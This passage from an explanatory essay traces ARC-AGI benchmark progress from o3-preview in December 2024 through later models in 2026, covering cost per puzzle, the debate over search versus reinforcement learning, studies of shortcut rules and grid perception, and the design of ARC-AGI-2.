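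ARC Prize has since abandoned the price behind that second judgement, and using o3-pro's price instead moves the points most of the way back. The models can also be compared by token use, which does not depend on the price list. At high effort, o1 used 22,000 tokens per puzzle and scored 35%. At low compute, o3-preview used 335,000, about fifteen times as many, and scored 75.7%. With that many tokens, o1 would have reached about 70% if its score had kept rising at its average rate from low to high effort, or about 56% at the slower rate between medium and high effort.

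o3 beat o1's extended curve by somewhere between 6 and 20 points. The true lead was probably near the top of that range or above it, because a model's gains usually shrink as its effort rises. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this levelling off as typical for a single model. Practice on ARC puzzles could account for some of the lead. Ord's argument partly holds: much of the apparent distance between o1 and o3 on the chart came from a larger budget, and the published data did not show how much of the rest came from a better model and how much from better preparation.

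A logarithmic return may still be worth paying for in research. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility of threshold effects, where a single $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query cannot. ARC puzzles have no such payoff, since a person will solve most of them for a few dollars.

### The puzzles that o3 still failed

With 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, o3 still missed 8.5% of the public set, or about 34 puzzles. Chollet wrote that it failed "some very easy tasks", and took this as a sign of fundamental differences from human intelligence. Willison reproduced one of the failed puzzles from the announcement. He describes the task as drawing a line between single blue squares and changing every rectangle the line crosses to blue.

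ARC Prize did not know what the puzzles o3 failed had in common. It released o3's attempts and asked outside researchers to look for an explanation beyond grid size or the number of colours. It described the puzzles as straightforward for humans, but it judged this by inspection and gave no human success rates for them in the announcement. People in the New York University study averaged about 60% on the same public set, far below o3's score. Chollet's argument is about the particular puzzles o3 missed, and it would be stronger with evidence that nearly everyone solves them.

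A system can fail a task after 1,024 attempts either because almost none of them produced the right grid or because some did and the system did not choose it. In either case, more samples would help little unless the method of choosing also improved.

Later language models have nearly eliminated these failures on easy puzzles. In the puzzle-by-puzzle results of ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's model missed four of the 400 public puzzles at high effort and five at maximum effort. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, so training data may have helped, but Opus 5 also scored 97.5% on the semi-private set.

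### The o3 that OpenAI released

The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 was not the one ARC Prize had tested in December. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model could process images, was tuned for chat and other products, and had less test-time compute available than the December version. OpenAI also said that it had not trained the released model directly on ARC puzzles.

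The released o3 scored 41% on the semi-private set at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, the connection often timed out before it answered, so it completed only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize kept the 82% off the leaderboard. The 37 were not a fair sample, because o3 was more accurate on the puzzles it answered sooner, and lower-effort models had done worse on the puzzles it didn't answer.

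ARC Prize expected fuller testing to bring the score down, and it did. In ARC Prize's mid-2025 results, o3 at high effort scored 60.8% at $0.50 a puzzle. o3-pro scored 59.3% at $4.16 a puzzle, more than eight times the cost. The difference in score is well within the margin of error, so the extra spending brought no measurable improvement. When ARC Prize compared individual puzzles in April, it also found that high effort used more tokens than medium effort to reach the same answers on the easier ones.

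The released o3 scored about 15 points lower than the preview and cost about a fiftieth as much, if the preview is priced at o3-pro's rate. Ord put the gain from o1 to the released o3 at 22 points at medium effort, about half of the 45-point gain to the low-compute preview. It was the lower cost that impressed him. The released o3 scored 60.8% at $0.50 a puzzle, while o1 at medium effort had scored 31% at $0.79. This is the like-for-like evidence he had asked for in January, and it shows o3 solving almost twice as many puzzles for less money. Some of that gain may still come from exposure to the public puzzles, which ARC Prize considered likely even without deliberate training.

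### The price of a similar score since 2024

Later models soon reached scores similar to the preview's at far lower prices. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for $0.49 a puzzle, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview, a version that uses more computing per question, matched the preview's high-compute score of 87.5% at a presumed cost of about $44 a puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the benchmarks, gives scores and costs for the models that followed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% for $0.52 a puzzle, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his review of the model, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

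| Date | System | Semi-private score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, low compute | 75.7% | $27 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, high compute | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Mid-2025 | o3 as released, high effort | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview | 87.5% | about $44, presumed |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
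| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

Purpose-built searches also became cheaper. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) puts Berman's 2024 search at about $29 a puzzle. It reports that his 2025 version, built on xAI's Grok 4, scored 79.6% at $8.42 a puzzle, and that Eric Pang's search scored 77.1% at an estimated $2.56. Both cost less than o3-preview, which needed $27 for a similar score.

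In their own experiment, Moghe and Chin kept the model the same and changed only how it used its computing. They used DeepSeek V3.2, an openly available model, with its reasoning mode off, and did not train it on ARC puzzles themselves. When the model answered in one go, it solved 15.5% of the public evaluation set. In their first system, five copies of the model study the examples separately and write notes on possible patterns. Another copy reads all the notes and writes a Python program, which the system checks against the examples. This system solved 57.5% at $0.25 a puzzle. A second system, which can send out new copies to look for different patterns when a program fails badly, solved 67.25% at $0.62 a puzzle.

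Sampling more programs from the same notes soon stopped helping, while adding copies at the note-taking stage brought larger gains. The result comes from public puzzles that may have been in DeepSeek's training data, but every system in the comparison would have shared that advantage. It suggests that, in this system, what was repeated mattered more than how many times it was repeated.

### Fewer tokens or cheaper tokens

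The cost per puzzle is the number of tokens used multiplied by the price per token. Vahdati and colleagues calculate that the cost per puzzle of a high score fell 390-fold in a year, from $4,500 for o3-preview to $11.64 for GPT-5.2 Pro. They attribute this largely to less parallel computing per puzzle, meaning fewer simultaneous attempts. At o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, $11.64 buys about 146,000 tokens, while o3-preview used 57 million. Unless GPT-5.2 Pro's tokens were much cheaper than o3-pro's, nearly all of the fall came from using fewer tokens.

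Cheaper tokens contributed to lower costs in at least one case. On ARC-AGI-2, the released o3 cost $2.52 a puzzle at medium effort in April 2025 and $0.83 at high effort by mid-2025. Higher effort normally takes more tokens, so the price per token had probably dropped.

The price of a later, smaller Google model sets rough limits on how much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's lower cost came from cheaper tokens and how much from using fewer. Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives that model's price as $3.75 per million output tokens, about a twentieth of o3-pro's. At that price, o3-preview's high-compute run would still cost about $214 a puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro's $0.52 a puzzle would buy about 139,000 output tokens, roughly a four-hundredth of what o3-preview used. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the larger of the two Google models, so its tokens probably cost at least as much as Flash's.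 If so, it used at most 139,000 tokens a puzzle. Cheaper tokens would then account for a factor of at most about twenty in the almost 9,000-fold fall in cost, and fewer tokens for a factor of at least 400.

o3-preview spent about 56,000 tokens on a single attempt, so Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly every puzzle with no more tokens than o3 needed for two or three attempts. Test-time compute per puzzle fell steeply while scores rose. Growth in test-time compute therefore can't explain the improvement after December 2024, though it does explain part of o3's own score. The later models must have got more out of each attempt, whether through better training methods, larger training runs or more practice on puzzles like these.

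Raising a single model's effort setting still adds a few points, up to a limit. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, Opus 4.8 scored between 88.0% at $0.67 a puzzle and 92.5% at $2.33, depending on its effort setting. Mowshowitz reports that the updated Gemini 3 Deep Think was Gemini 3.1 Pro running in a more expensive configuration. Vahdati and colleagues give Deep Think's score as 96% for $7.17 a puzzle, so spending about fourteen times as much on what seems to be the same model brought no gain when scores were already close to the maximum.

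### Forecasts and human pay

In December 2024 ARC Prize said it had paid people roughly $5 for each puzzle, and that o3's abilities would compete with human work on price "within a fairly short timeline". Ord put the human price at $3 and expected a longer wait. He used an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and added a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in the price of computing, which together make results about four times cheaper each year. At that rate, a fall from $3,000 to $3 takes five years, so he described o3 as a glimpse of what people could buy for a normal price in 2030. He gave the figure with wide uncertainty and said his best guess was less than six years.

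The wait turned out to be about fourteen months. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 beat o3-preview's 87.5% for $1.88 a puzzle, less than both estimates of human pay. At Ord's rate of decline, that score should still have cost about $600 a puzzle. A model matched ordinary human accuracy for less than human pay even earlier. In mid-2025, the released o3 scored 60.8% for $0.50 a puzzle, close to the 60.2% that online workers averaged on the public evaluation set, although o3 was tested on different puzzles.

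Part of the error comes from the flat curve that Ord himself had described. If a tenfold increase in compute adds only five points, then a new model that scores twelve points higher at the same budget can match the old high-compute score with less than a hundredth of the compute, so a modest improvement in the model looks like an enormous fall in price. The 390-fold and 9,000-fold figures therefore exaggerate the progress, because they start from a run in which almost all the money went to the last twelve points. Measured from the low-compute run, the cost of a score of about 75% fell 54-fold in eleven months, from $27 to $0.49, which is still much faster than Ord's factor of four a year.

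Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes Ord's wider conclusion that AI labour was becoming less cost-effective compared with human labour. It separates spending more on the same task from spending more because the task is larger, which also takes a person longer. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 did not depend on getting better returns from heavier spending on the same task. ARC-AGI-1 fits that view, since the puzzles stayed the same size while the cost of solving one fell from about a thousand times what a person would be paid to a small fraction of that pay.

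In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* described OpenAI's latest model as scoring above 90% on ARC-AGI-1 at negligible cost. The benchmark is now saturated at the top, with ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sharing the highest score of 98.5% in ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026. No entry has exceeded that score since Claude Fable 5 reached it in June. Identical scores on a hundred puzzles suggest that these models may be missing the same one or two, which could be unusually hard or have ambiguous rules.

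Scores still vary lower on the list. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 22.7% in October 2026, and Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 74.0%, slightly below o3-preview at low compute. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters according to its name, scored 87.5% in August, the same as o3-preview with 1,024 attempts at each puzzle.

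## Was it compute or a new method? The debate over o3 in 2025

Later models matched o3-preview's scores with a tiny fraction of its tokens, so a large budget cannot be the main reason reasoning models learned to solve these puzzles. OpenAI did not publish o3's design, so through 2025 outsiders tried to infer it from token counts, remarks by OpenAI's staff, and similar models whose developers disclosed more. Chollet thought that o3 searched for a program to solve each puzzle. Others, including people at OpenAI, described it as an ordinary language model trained in a new way. The accounts differ on whether closing the gap took a new idea and, if so, what it was.

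### A search over written programs

In ARC Prize's December 2024 announcement, Chollet wrote that language models already had the reusable pieces of programs, and that the o-series models added the ability to combine them into new programs.

He speculated that o3 did this by exploring many possible chains of thought, each describing in words the steps that might solve the puzzle, while some kind of evaluator model guided the search. He compared this with Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero uses to look ahead through possible moves. On this view, each chain of thought is a program in ordinary language that the language model both writes and runs. The number of paths explored, including dead ends, would explain why one puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens.

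Chollet concluded that "architecture is everything" and that further progress depended on new ideas. If he was right, the conceptual gap was real, and OpenAI closed it by adding a mechanism that the GPT models lacked.

Chollet also named two limits of o3. First, unlike Greenblatt's solver, o3 could not run its programs on the examples, because the programs were written in ordinary language. He thought it had to rely instead on another model's judgement, which might fail on unfamiliar puzzles. Second, o3 could not learn to write and judge such programs by itself, as AlphaZero learns a board game by playing. Chollet thought it depended on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled. If so, the supply of expert labour would restrict how far the method could go.

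### One language model with a new kind of training

Nathan Lambert rejected the search account in Interconnects on the day of the announcement. He wrote that there was "no evidence other than hearsay" that o3 used tree search, and that the simplest explanation was o1's design and training method on a larger scale. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, OpenAI's Nat McAleese similarly said that the o-series models were still "just" language models, and that more reinforcement learning explained o3's lead over o1.

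Reinforcement learning of this kind starts with problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes several chains of thought for each problem. A checker marks the final answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the successful chains more likely. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote 16 answers per question during this training, according to slides from Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R (2026).

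The procedure resembles Greenblatt's program search, since both generate many attempts and keep those that pass a check. But Greenblatt's solver discarded what it had found after each puzzle, while reinforcement learning stores the result in the weights, so the model can solve later problems in fewer attempts.

According to Lambert, the only thing added at answer time was sampling, in which o3 wrote many separate chains of thought and returned the most common answer. He showed that this fitted the token counts. People had speculated about elaborate search because o3 used tens of millions of tokens per puzzle, far too many for a single chain. Divided among 1,024 samples, that came to about 56,000 tokens each, which a model can write in one chain.

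The running time fits less well. ARC Prize reported 1.3 minutes per puzzle for the six-sample run. To write 56,000 tokens in that time, o3 would have needed to produce about 700 tokens a second, which is very fast for a large model writing one token after another. A search that explored several branches at once would explain this, but so would special hardware or an average taken over puzzles that ran side by side.

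*Beating ARC the hard way* (2024), by an OpenAI employee who did not work on the o-series, describes o3 as thinking of possible solutions and testing them until one works, while sometimes considering giving up or guessing. This is search in the sense that Chollet meant, but one model does all of it in a single chain of thought. This account narrows the disagreement to whether OpenAI built a system around the model to propose and check solutions or trained the model to do both.

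Mitchell compared the two accounts in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* and wrote that she did not know which was correct. She had first called o3's method brute force, but withdrew the term because a trained model guides what o3 tries. She preferred "heuristic search", the term for what chess programs do.

The training account also leaves room for a conceptual gap, though a different one from Chollet's. The language model's design could stay the same, and the missing piece was a way to train it on its own reasoning. Reinforcement learning was an old technique, but it may have needed a strong model to start from. Lambert quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that developers scaled up language models because earlier ones "weren't smart enough" for an older form of reinforcement learning. If the same was true of reasoning, compute made the idea usable rather than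 replacing it.

### What six samples and DeepSeek's models showed

ARC Prize tested o3 at two compute budgets, and the results give some evidence about where its score came from. With six samples per puzzle, o3 scored about 41 points higher than o1 at high effort, and increasing the number of samples to 1,024 added only 12 more points. Voting among six answers cannot turn a weak solver into a strong one, so o3's individual attempts must already have been good.

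The gains from voting are also limited. In an example from the Stanford slides, voting raised the language model Minerva's score on a mathematics benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains leveled off before 100 samples. If o3 followed the same pattern, most of its 1,024 samples added little, and its extra 12 points came from the first hundred. Alternatively, OpenAI may have chosen among the samples by a better method than voting. Results at two sample budgets are too few to tell which explanation is right.

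The best early comparison came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which published the weights of two reasoning models and a description of their training in January 2025. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning without any human-labelled reasoning. For R1, it also used examples of good reasoning. ARC Prize tested both on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1:

| Model | Labelled reasoning in training | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
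|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | No | 14% | 11,000 | $0.11 |
| R1 | Yes | 15.8% | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| o1, low effort | Yes, by ARC Prize's guess | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |

R1-Zero scored almost three times GPT-4o's 5%, with no search at answer time. It also did nearly as well as R1 on a mathematics competition, scoring 71% against R1's 76%, while the model DeepSeek had started from scored about 40%. ARC Prize concluded that expert labels are unnecessary where a computer can check the answers, though it thought they were still needed to extend reasoning to other subjects. Chollet's second limit therefore no longer held for reasoning models in general, less than six weeks after he stated it.

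The R1 results weaken the search account less, since 14% is far below 75.7%. ARC Prize still listed o3-preview as using "search + sampling", and distinguished branching at each step of a chain from sampling whole chains. But it listed o1 as using neither. By that classification, a model without search had raised the score from GPT-4o's 5% to 35%, so search can explain only the gain from o1 to o3.

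Outsiders can now test the training account more directly, because they can download much stronger models. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new ARC-style puzzles, which they reviewed by hand. They ran open models in reasoning mode with the developers' recommended settings and averaged the accuracy of single answers over three runs. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B solved 63.5% of the test grids, while Qwen3-32B, a slightly larger model from the previous generation, solved 10.5%.

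A single language model can therefore solve most new puzzles of this kind without voting or external search. The puzzles are simpler than many in ARC-AGI-1, and Alibaba may have trained Qwen3.5 on similar ones. Still, the result shows that this kind of performance does not require Chollet's extra machinery. That weakens the case for assuming that o3 had it, though it does not establish how o3-preview worked.

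### The compute that a price per answer leaves out

A reasoning model uses compute both in training and when answering. OpenAI's announcement of o1, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, reported that performance improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. The charts of score against cost per puzzle show only the compute used for thinking. A developer pays for training once, and token counts don't show how much it spent.

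The research institute Epoch AI collected the little that developers had disclosed about training compute by mid-2025. An OpenAI chart showed o3 using ten times as much training compute as o1. Epoch AI thinks this comparison almost certainly covers only reinforcement learning, because the chart also included an early version of o1 that used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25% on a difficult mathematics competition. A model with so little training in total could hardly have done so.

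Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 to reason took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and cost around $1 million, a fifth of the cost of its initial training on text. The model wrote about two trillion tokens during its reasoning training, some 130 times as many as o3-preview used in all four of its ARC runs. Spread over ten million questions, the $1 million would add ten cents to each. Training a reasoning model can use far more compute than test runs like o3's, even though the expense of those runs made test-time compute look like the main cost of reasoning.

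DeepSeek's results also show that this training raised the accuracy of a single answer towards a level that had previously taken many attempts. A contributor to the forum discussion *What is o3's base model?* read the figures off DeepSeek's chart of R1-Zero's progress. A single answer was right 45% of the time after 2,000 training steps, 55% after 4,000 and 67% after 8,000, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount. The accuracy of a vote among 16 answers was already close to its maximum.

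However, the two kinds of compute are hard to separate. According to the Stanford slides, R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training as they became more accurate, so reinforcement learning taught the model both to use more test-time compute and to use it better. This helps explain why a reasoning-effort setting works on o1, while GPT-4o needed Greenblatt's external search to benefit from more test-time compute.

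The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI made o1 by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. If so, GPT-4o scored 5% by answering directly, 43% with Greenblatt's search, and 35% by thinking at length after reinforcement learning. This would be strong evidence that GPT-4o already had much of the knowledge the puzzles require, and that search and reinforcement learning were two ways to draw on it.

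In January 2025, Amodei wrote that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on reinforcement learning was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions or billions. Epoch AI expected that if reinforcement-learning compute kept growing as fast as it had from o1 to o3, it would reach the limits of the largest training runs within about a year and then grow more slowly. But a good score does not prove a large budget. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning did well on other benchmarks even though its reinforcement learning used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of its initial training. This was partly because Microsoft also trained it on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. A closely related version solved only 7% of the new puzzles by Mondorf and colleagues.

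According to McAleese's explanation and OpenAI's chart, much of the improvement from o1 to o3 came from compute spent on training with an existing method. The earlier improvement from GPT-4o to o1 depended on introducing that method. People who argued over whether o3's gains came from compute or a new idea often had different steps in mind.

### Whether correct answers rest on the intended rules

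Both accounts concern how o3 produced its answers, but a system could adapt to each puzzle and still learn the wrong lesson from it. Mitchell described a program that learned to play *Breakout* very well, then did much worse when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had learned which actions suited which patterns of pixels, without any general idea of a paddle or a ball.

She and colleagues, led by Claas Beger, tested for this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that Mitchell and others published in 2023. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 tests. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people.

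The researchers gave the tests to the released o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had one attempt to produce the grid and state its rule in words. Team members classified each rule as the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or a wrong one that did not fit them. When four of them separately classified the same 192 rules, they agreed on about 85%. The team compared the models' answers and rules with those that online workers gave in the 2023 study, where the workers saw the puzzles as pictures.

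The main comparison gave the models the grids as digits, at medium effort and with the option of running Python:

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% |
| People | 73% | 7% |

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. Its rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test. In another puzzle, about what lies above or below, o3 told the cells apart by which colour had the larger number. This worked only because the researchers happened to give the odd colour a higher number in both examples. People looking at a picture never see those numbers. Like the left-hand-column rule in the two-by-two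 puzzle, such rules can fit every example and fail on the next grid.

The models had the most difficulty with puzzles about which shape lies on top of another. About 71% of the rules that fitted the examples in these puzzles were unintended, and few mentioned depth. Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle.

The human figure is uncertain because the team could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers, which were missing or unclear. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true difference could be smaller than the table shows. The percentages also don't account for how many puzzles each solver got right. o3 gave both the correct grid and the intended rule on about 55% of the tests, while people did so on between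 54% and 68%.

GPT-4o got only 14.6% of the grids right on the same tests. Even if we disregard every answer that rested on an unintended or wrong rule, o3 solved almost four times as many, so shortcuts cannot explain most of the improvement. But the study does undermine the inference, which many people had drawn from o3's human-level score, that o3 had a human-like grasp of the concepts.

A stated rule might not reflect how the model found its answer. The team checked whether the rules matched the grids, and with text input, o3's did in 98% of cases. But when they ran a subset of 48 tests three times, only 54% of o3's rules fell into the same category every time. o3 seems to have no fixed way of solving a given puzzle, so a single run is better evidence of its general tendencies than of what it understands about any one puzzle.

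The study also bears on Chollet's first limit, that o3 could not run its programs. Python access gave the models that ability, but with text input it did not help o3, which scored 77.1% without it and 75.6% with it. Claude and Gemini also did slightly worse with Python, while the smaller o4-mini improved from 70.8% to 77.7%. Checking by reasoning alone was apparently good enough on simple puzzles, but it may not be on harder ones, where a mistake in a long chain of reasoning is more likely and a wrong rule is harder to notice.

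Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&", leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, fell from 77.2% to 63.2% on the public evaluation set in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. These drops of about 14 points brought it down to roughly the 64% that online workers averaged on the same puzzles with three attempts.

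Mondorf and colleagues found a similar unevenness with a stricter test. Their puzzles have ten test grids each, and the best model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If the model had always gotten either all ten grids right or none, that share would have been about 63%, the same as its accuracy on single grids. If its correct answers had been spread randomly across the grids, it would have been about 1%. This suggests that models often have a rule that works on only some grids, or make mistakes while applying the right one.

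The same researchers looked at how the models represent puzzles internally. Puzzles that involved the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, had similar representations even when their rules were otherwise very different. Puzzles that shared a concept such as "inside and outside" grouped together less clearly. This fits the undisputed part of Chollet's theory, that language models hold a stock of reusable operations. It also fits the finding that the models often miss the concept a puzzle's designer had in mind.

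### Grid size and perception

A few days after the announcement, AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar proposed a different reason for o3's jump. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, he sorted the 400 public puzzles by the total number of cells in their example grids. Earlier language models solved many of the smallest puzzles but had trouble above about 512 cells, while o3 could handle up to perhaps 4,096. Most of the puzzles have around 1,000 cells, so a model that becomes able to handle puzzles of that size will suddenly solve most of the benchmark.

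Bober-Irizar found from the New York University study's results that a puzzle's size made no difference to how many people solved it. o3 did better than the average person on small puzzles and worse on the largest ones.

Larger puzzles might also need more reasoning, so he tested the effect of size separately. He took 39 puzzles that o1-mini had solved and doubled every row and column, which quadruples the grid's area without changing the rule. o1-mini solved only eight of the enlarged versions. It had already found the rules in the smaller versions, so it must have failed either to recognise the pattern in the larger grids or to write out a larger answer without mistakes.

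Bober-Irizar partly blamed the input format for older models' low scores. A language model receives a grid as one long line of digits, so two cells that touch vertically can be 60 tokens apart. He and a colleague had found earlier that letting models such as GPT-4 also read the grids column by column could as much as double their scores. He concluded that ARC-AGI-1 understated the reasoning of older models and might overstate o3's improvement. If so, part of the supposed conceptual gap was difficulty reading and writing grids, and o3 crossed a threshold in handling long inputs.

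The ConceptARC results support this. With text input and Python, o3 scored 80% on counting puzzles, where the answer is often a single short row, while people scored 61%. On puzzles that require removing stray cells and reproducing the rest of the grid, o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%. The same effect may also have contributed to Greenblatt's result, because a Python program wrote the answer grid and GPT-4o did not have to copy hundreds of digits correctly.

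Showing the models pictures does not solve the problem. At the same effort setting, o3's score on ConceptARC fell from 77.1% to 5.6% when it received images, and reached 29.2% when it could also use Python to analyse them. With Python, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the images, more often than it produced the right grid. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) suggest that each format has a weakness, since text flattens the grid into a line, while the patches a model divides an image into may not line up with the cells. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also identifies perception as the bottleneck for models that process images.

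Perception is not a complete explanation. The results on enlarged puzzles came from a model that OpenAI had already surpassed, and a sample of 39 is small. It is also unclear whether difficulty with size should excuse a model, since Bober-Irizar himself noted that a general intelligence ought to cope with larger grids. His finding fits either account of how o3 works, because both reinforcement learning and search could make a model more reliable on long inputs. It mainly affects how much reasoning ability we should infer from the jump.

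### Which claims survive

Chollet's claim that larger versions of GPT-4 would not have solved the puzzles has held up, and his critics agree with it. Neither Lambert nor McAleese attributed o3's success to more of the old training. The claim that "architecture is everything" has held up less well. It is defensible if "architecture" includes how developers train a model, but R1-Zero and Qwen3.5 show that large gains can come from training alone. The gap was real in that the existing method was not closing it. But the idea that closed much of it combined familiar parts, and OpenAI then improved the result with more of the same training.

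Several questions about o3-preview itself remain open because only OpenAI has the data:

- **Practice on ARC puzzles.** ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training when it published the scores, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how many of the 75.7 points came from it.
- **The accuracy of one sample.** This would show directly how much of the low-compute score came from the model and how much from combining six answers.
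- **How OpenAI chose among the 1,024 answers.** Lambert and Mitchell assumed a vote, while Chollet assumed that an evaluator guided the search. Records of the process would settle the main dispute between them.
- **The underlying language model.** Lambert guessed that it was two to five times as large as o1's. If he was right, some of the gain came from ordinary scaling after all.

Outsiders cannot answer the first or last question from the attempts that ARC Prize released. They have begun running open models with and without each ingredient, but those tests show which methods are sufficient for a high score rather than which one OpenAI used.

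## ARC-AGI-2: from under 5% to 95% (March 2025 to September 2026)

In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which kept the grid format and the two attempts per puzzle but made the puzzles harder. Systems such as o3 that had scored between 50% and 76% on ARC-AGI-1 scored under 5% on the new set. If they had learned to work out unfamiliar rules in general, they should have kept much of their score. By July 2026 the best models scored above 90%.

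### What ARC Prize made harder

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes several faults in the first benchmark that its successor was meant to fix. One was that the 2020 contest entries together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly through brute-force search, so a correct answer on about half of the puzzles could reflect computing power rather than reasoning. For the new evaluation sets, ARC Prize removed every puzzle that a 2020 entry had solved.

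The organisers had also used the same 100 private puzzles in four contests and given entrants about 10,000 scores on them. Each score revealed a little about the hidden puzzles, so entrants could gradually tune their systems to that set. ARC-AGI-2 has three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each. Contestants see their scores on the semi-private set during a contest, and the private set decides the final ranking.

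The new puzzles generally have larger grids with more objects, and many of them combine rules in ways that were rare in ARC-AGI-1:

- Some define their own symbols. In one puzzle, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key, and any other shape with the same number of holes takes that rectangle's colour.
- Some apply several rules at once. The solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole that has its shape.
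- Others require a sequence of steps, such as placing objects one after another when the position of each depends on where the last one went.
- In others the rule depends on context. The solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and the colour of a shape's outline determines which side.

ARC Prize chose these features after studying how reasoning models failed. It reported in its launch post (ARC Prize, 2025) that the models consistently found and applied the rules when a puzzle had only one or very few. When a puzzle used symbols, they checked for symmetry and mirroring but did not work out that the symbols stood for something.

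The models may have lacked a separate ability needed to read symbols, or they may have been able to apply one rule but not reliably enough to apply five in a row. The low scores at launch fit either explanation.

### How people did on the same puzzles

ARC Prize had no official human score for the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, so it tested the new ones on 407 members of the public between November 2024 and May 2025. Participants worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes. They received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each puzzle they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at the test grids of the candidate puzzles and got 62% right, with a median time of 2.3 minutes. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between performance and occupation, programming skill or mathematical background.

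A candidate puzzle advanced only if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. After the final checks, two to ten people had tried each puzzle in the evaluation sets, and at least two of them had solved it. ARC Prize lists a "human panel" score of 100% because it discarded the puzzles that fewer than two people could solve. The selection rule also lets through some puzzles that most people fail. If only one person in five can solve a puzzle and ten people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is about 62%.

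The average participant scored 60%, according to ARC Prize's launch post. Chollet and colleagues report a 66% success rate across all attempts at the test grids in the final sets, and 75% when they average the success rates of individual puzzles. The 60% is the fairest comparison for a model that has to attempt every puzzle.

ARC Prize said that ARC-AGI-2 kept "the same relative ease for humans", and the accuracy figures support this, since online workers had averaged 64.2% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. But people took much longer, averaging about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet and colleagues put the ARC-AGI-2 average at 2.7 minutes, still more than five times as long. ARC-AGI-2 is harder for people too, though most can make up for it by spending more time.

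ARC Prize also used the test to calculate a human cost of $17 per puzzle, including the attendance fee, though it thought $2 to $5 was closer to what people would need to be paid.

### The launch scores and the limits of scaling

ARC Prize published these results with the new benchmark:

| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 64.2% | 60% | $17 |
| o3-preview, low compute | 75.7% | 4%, estimated | $200 |
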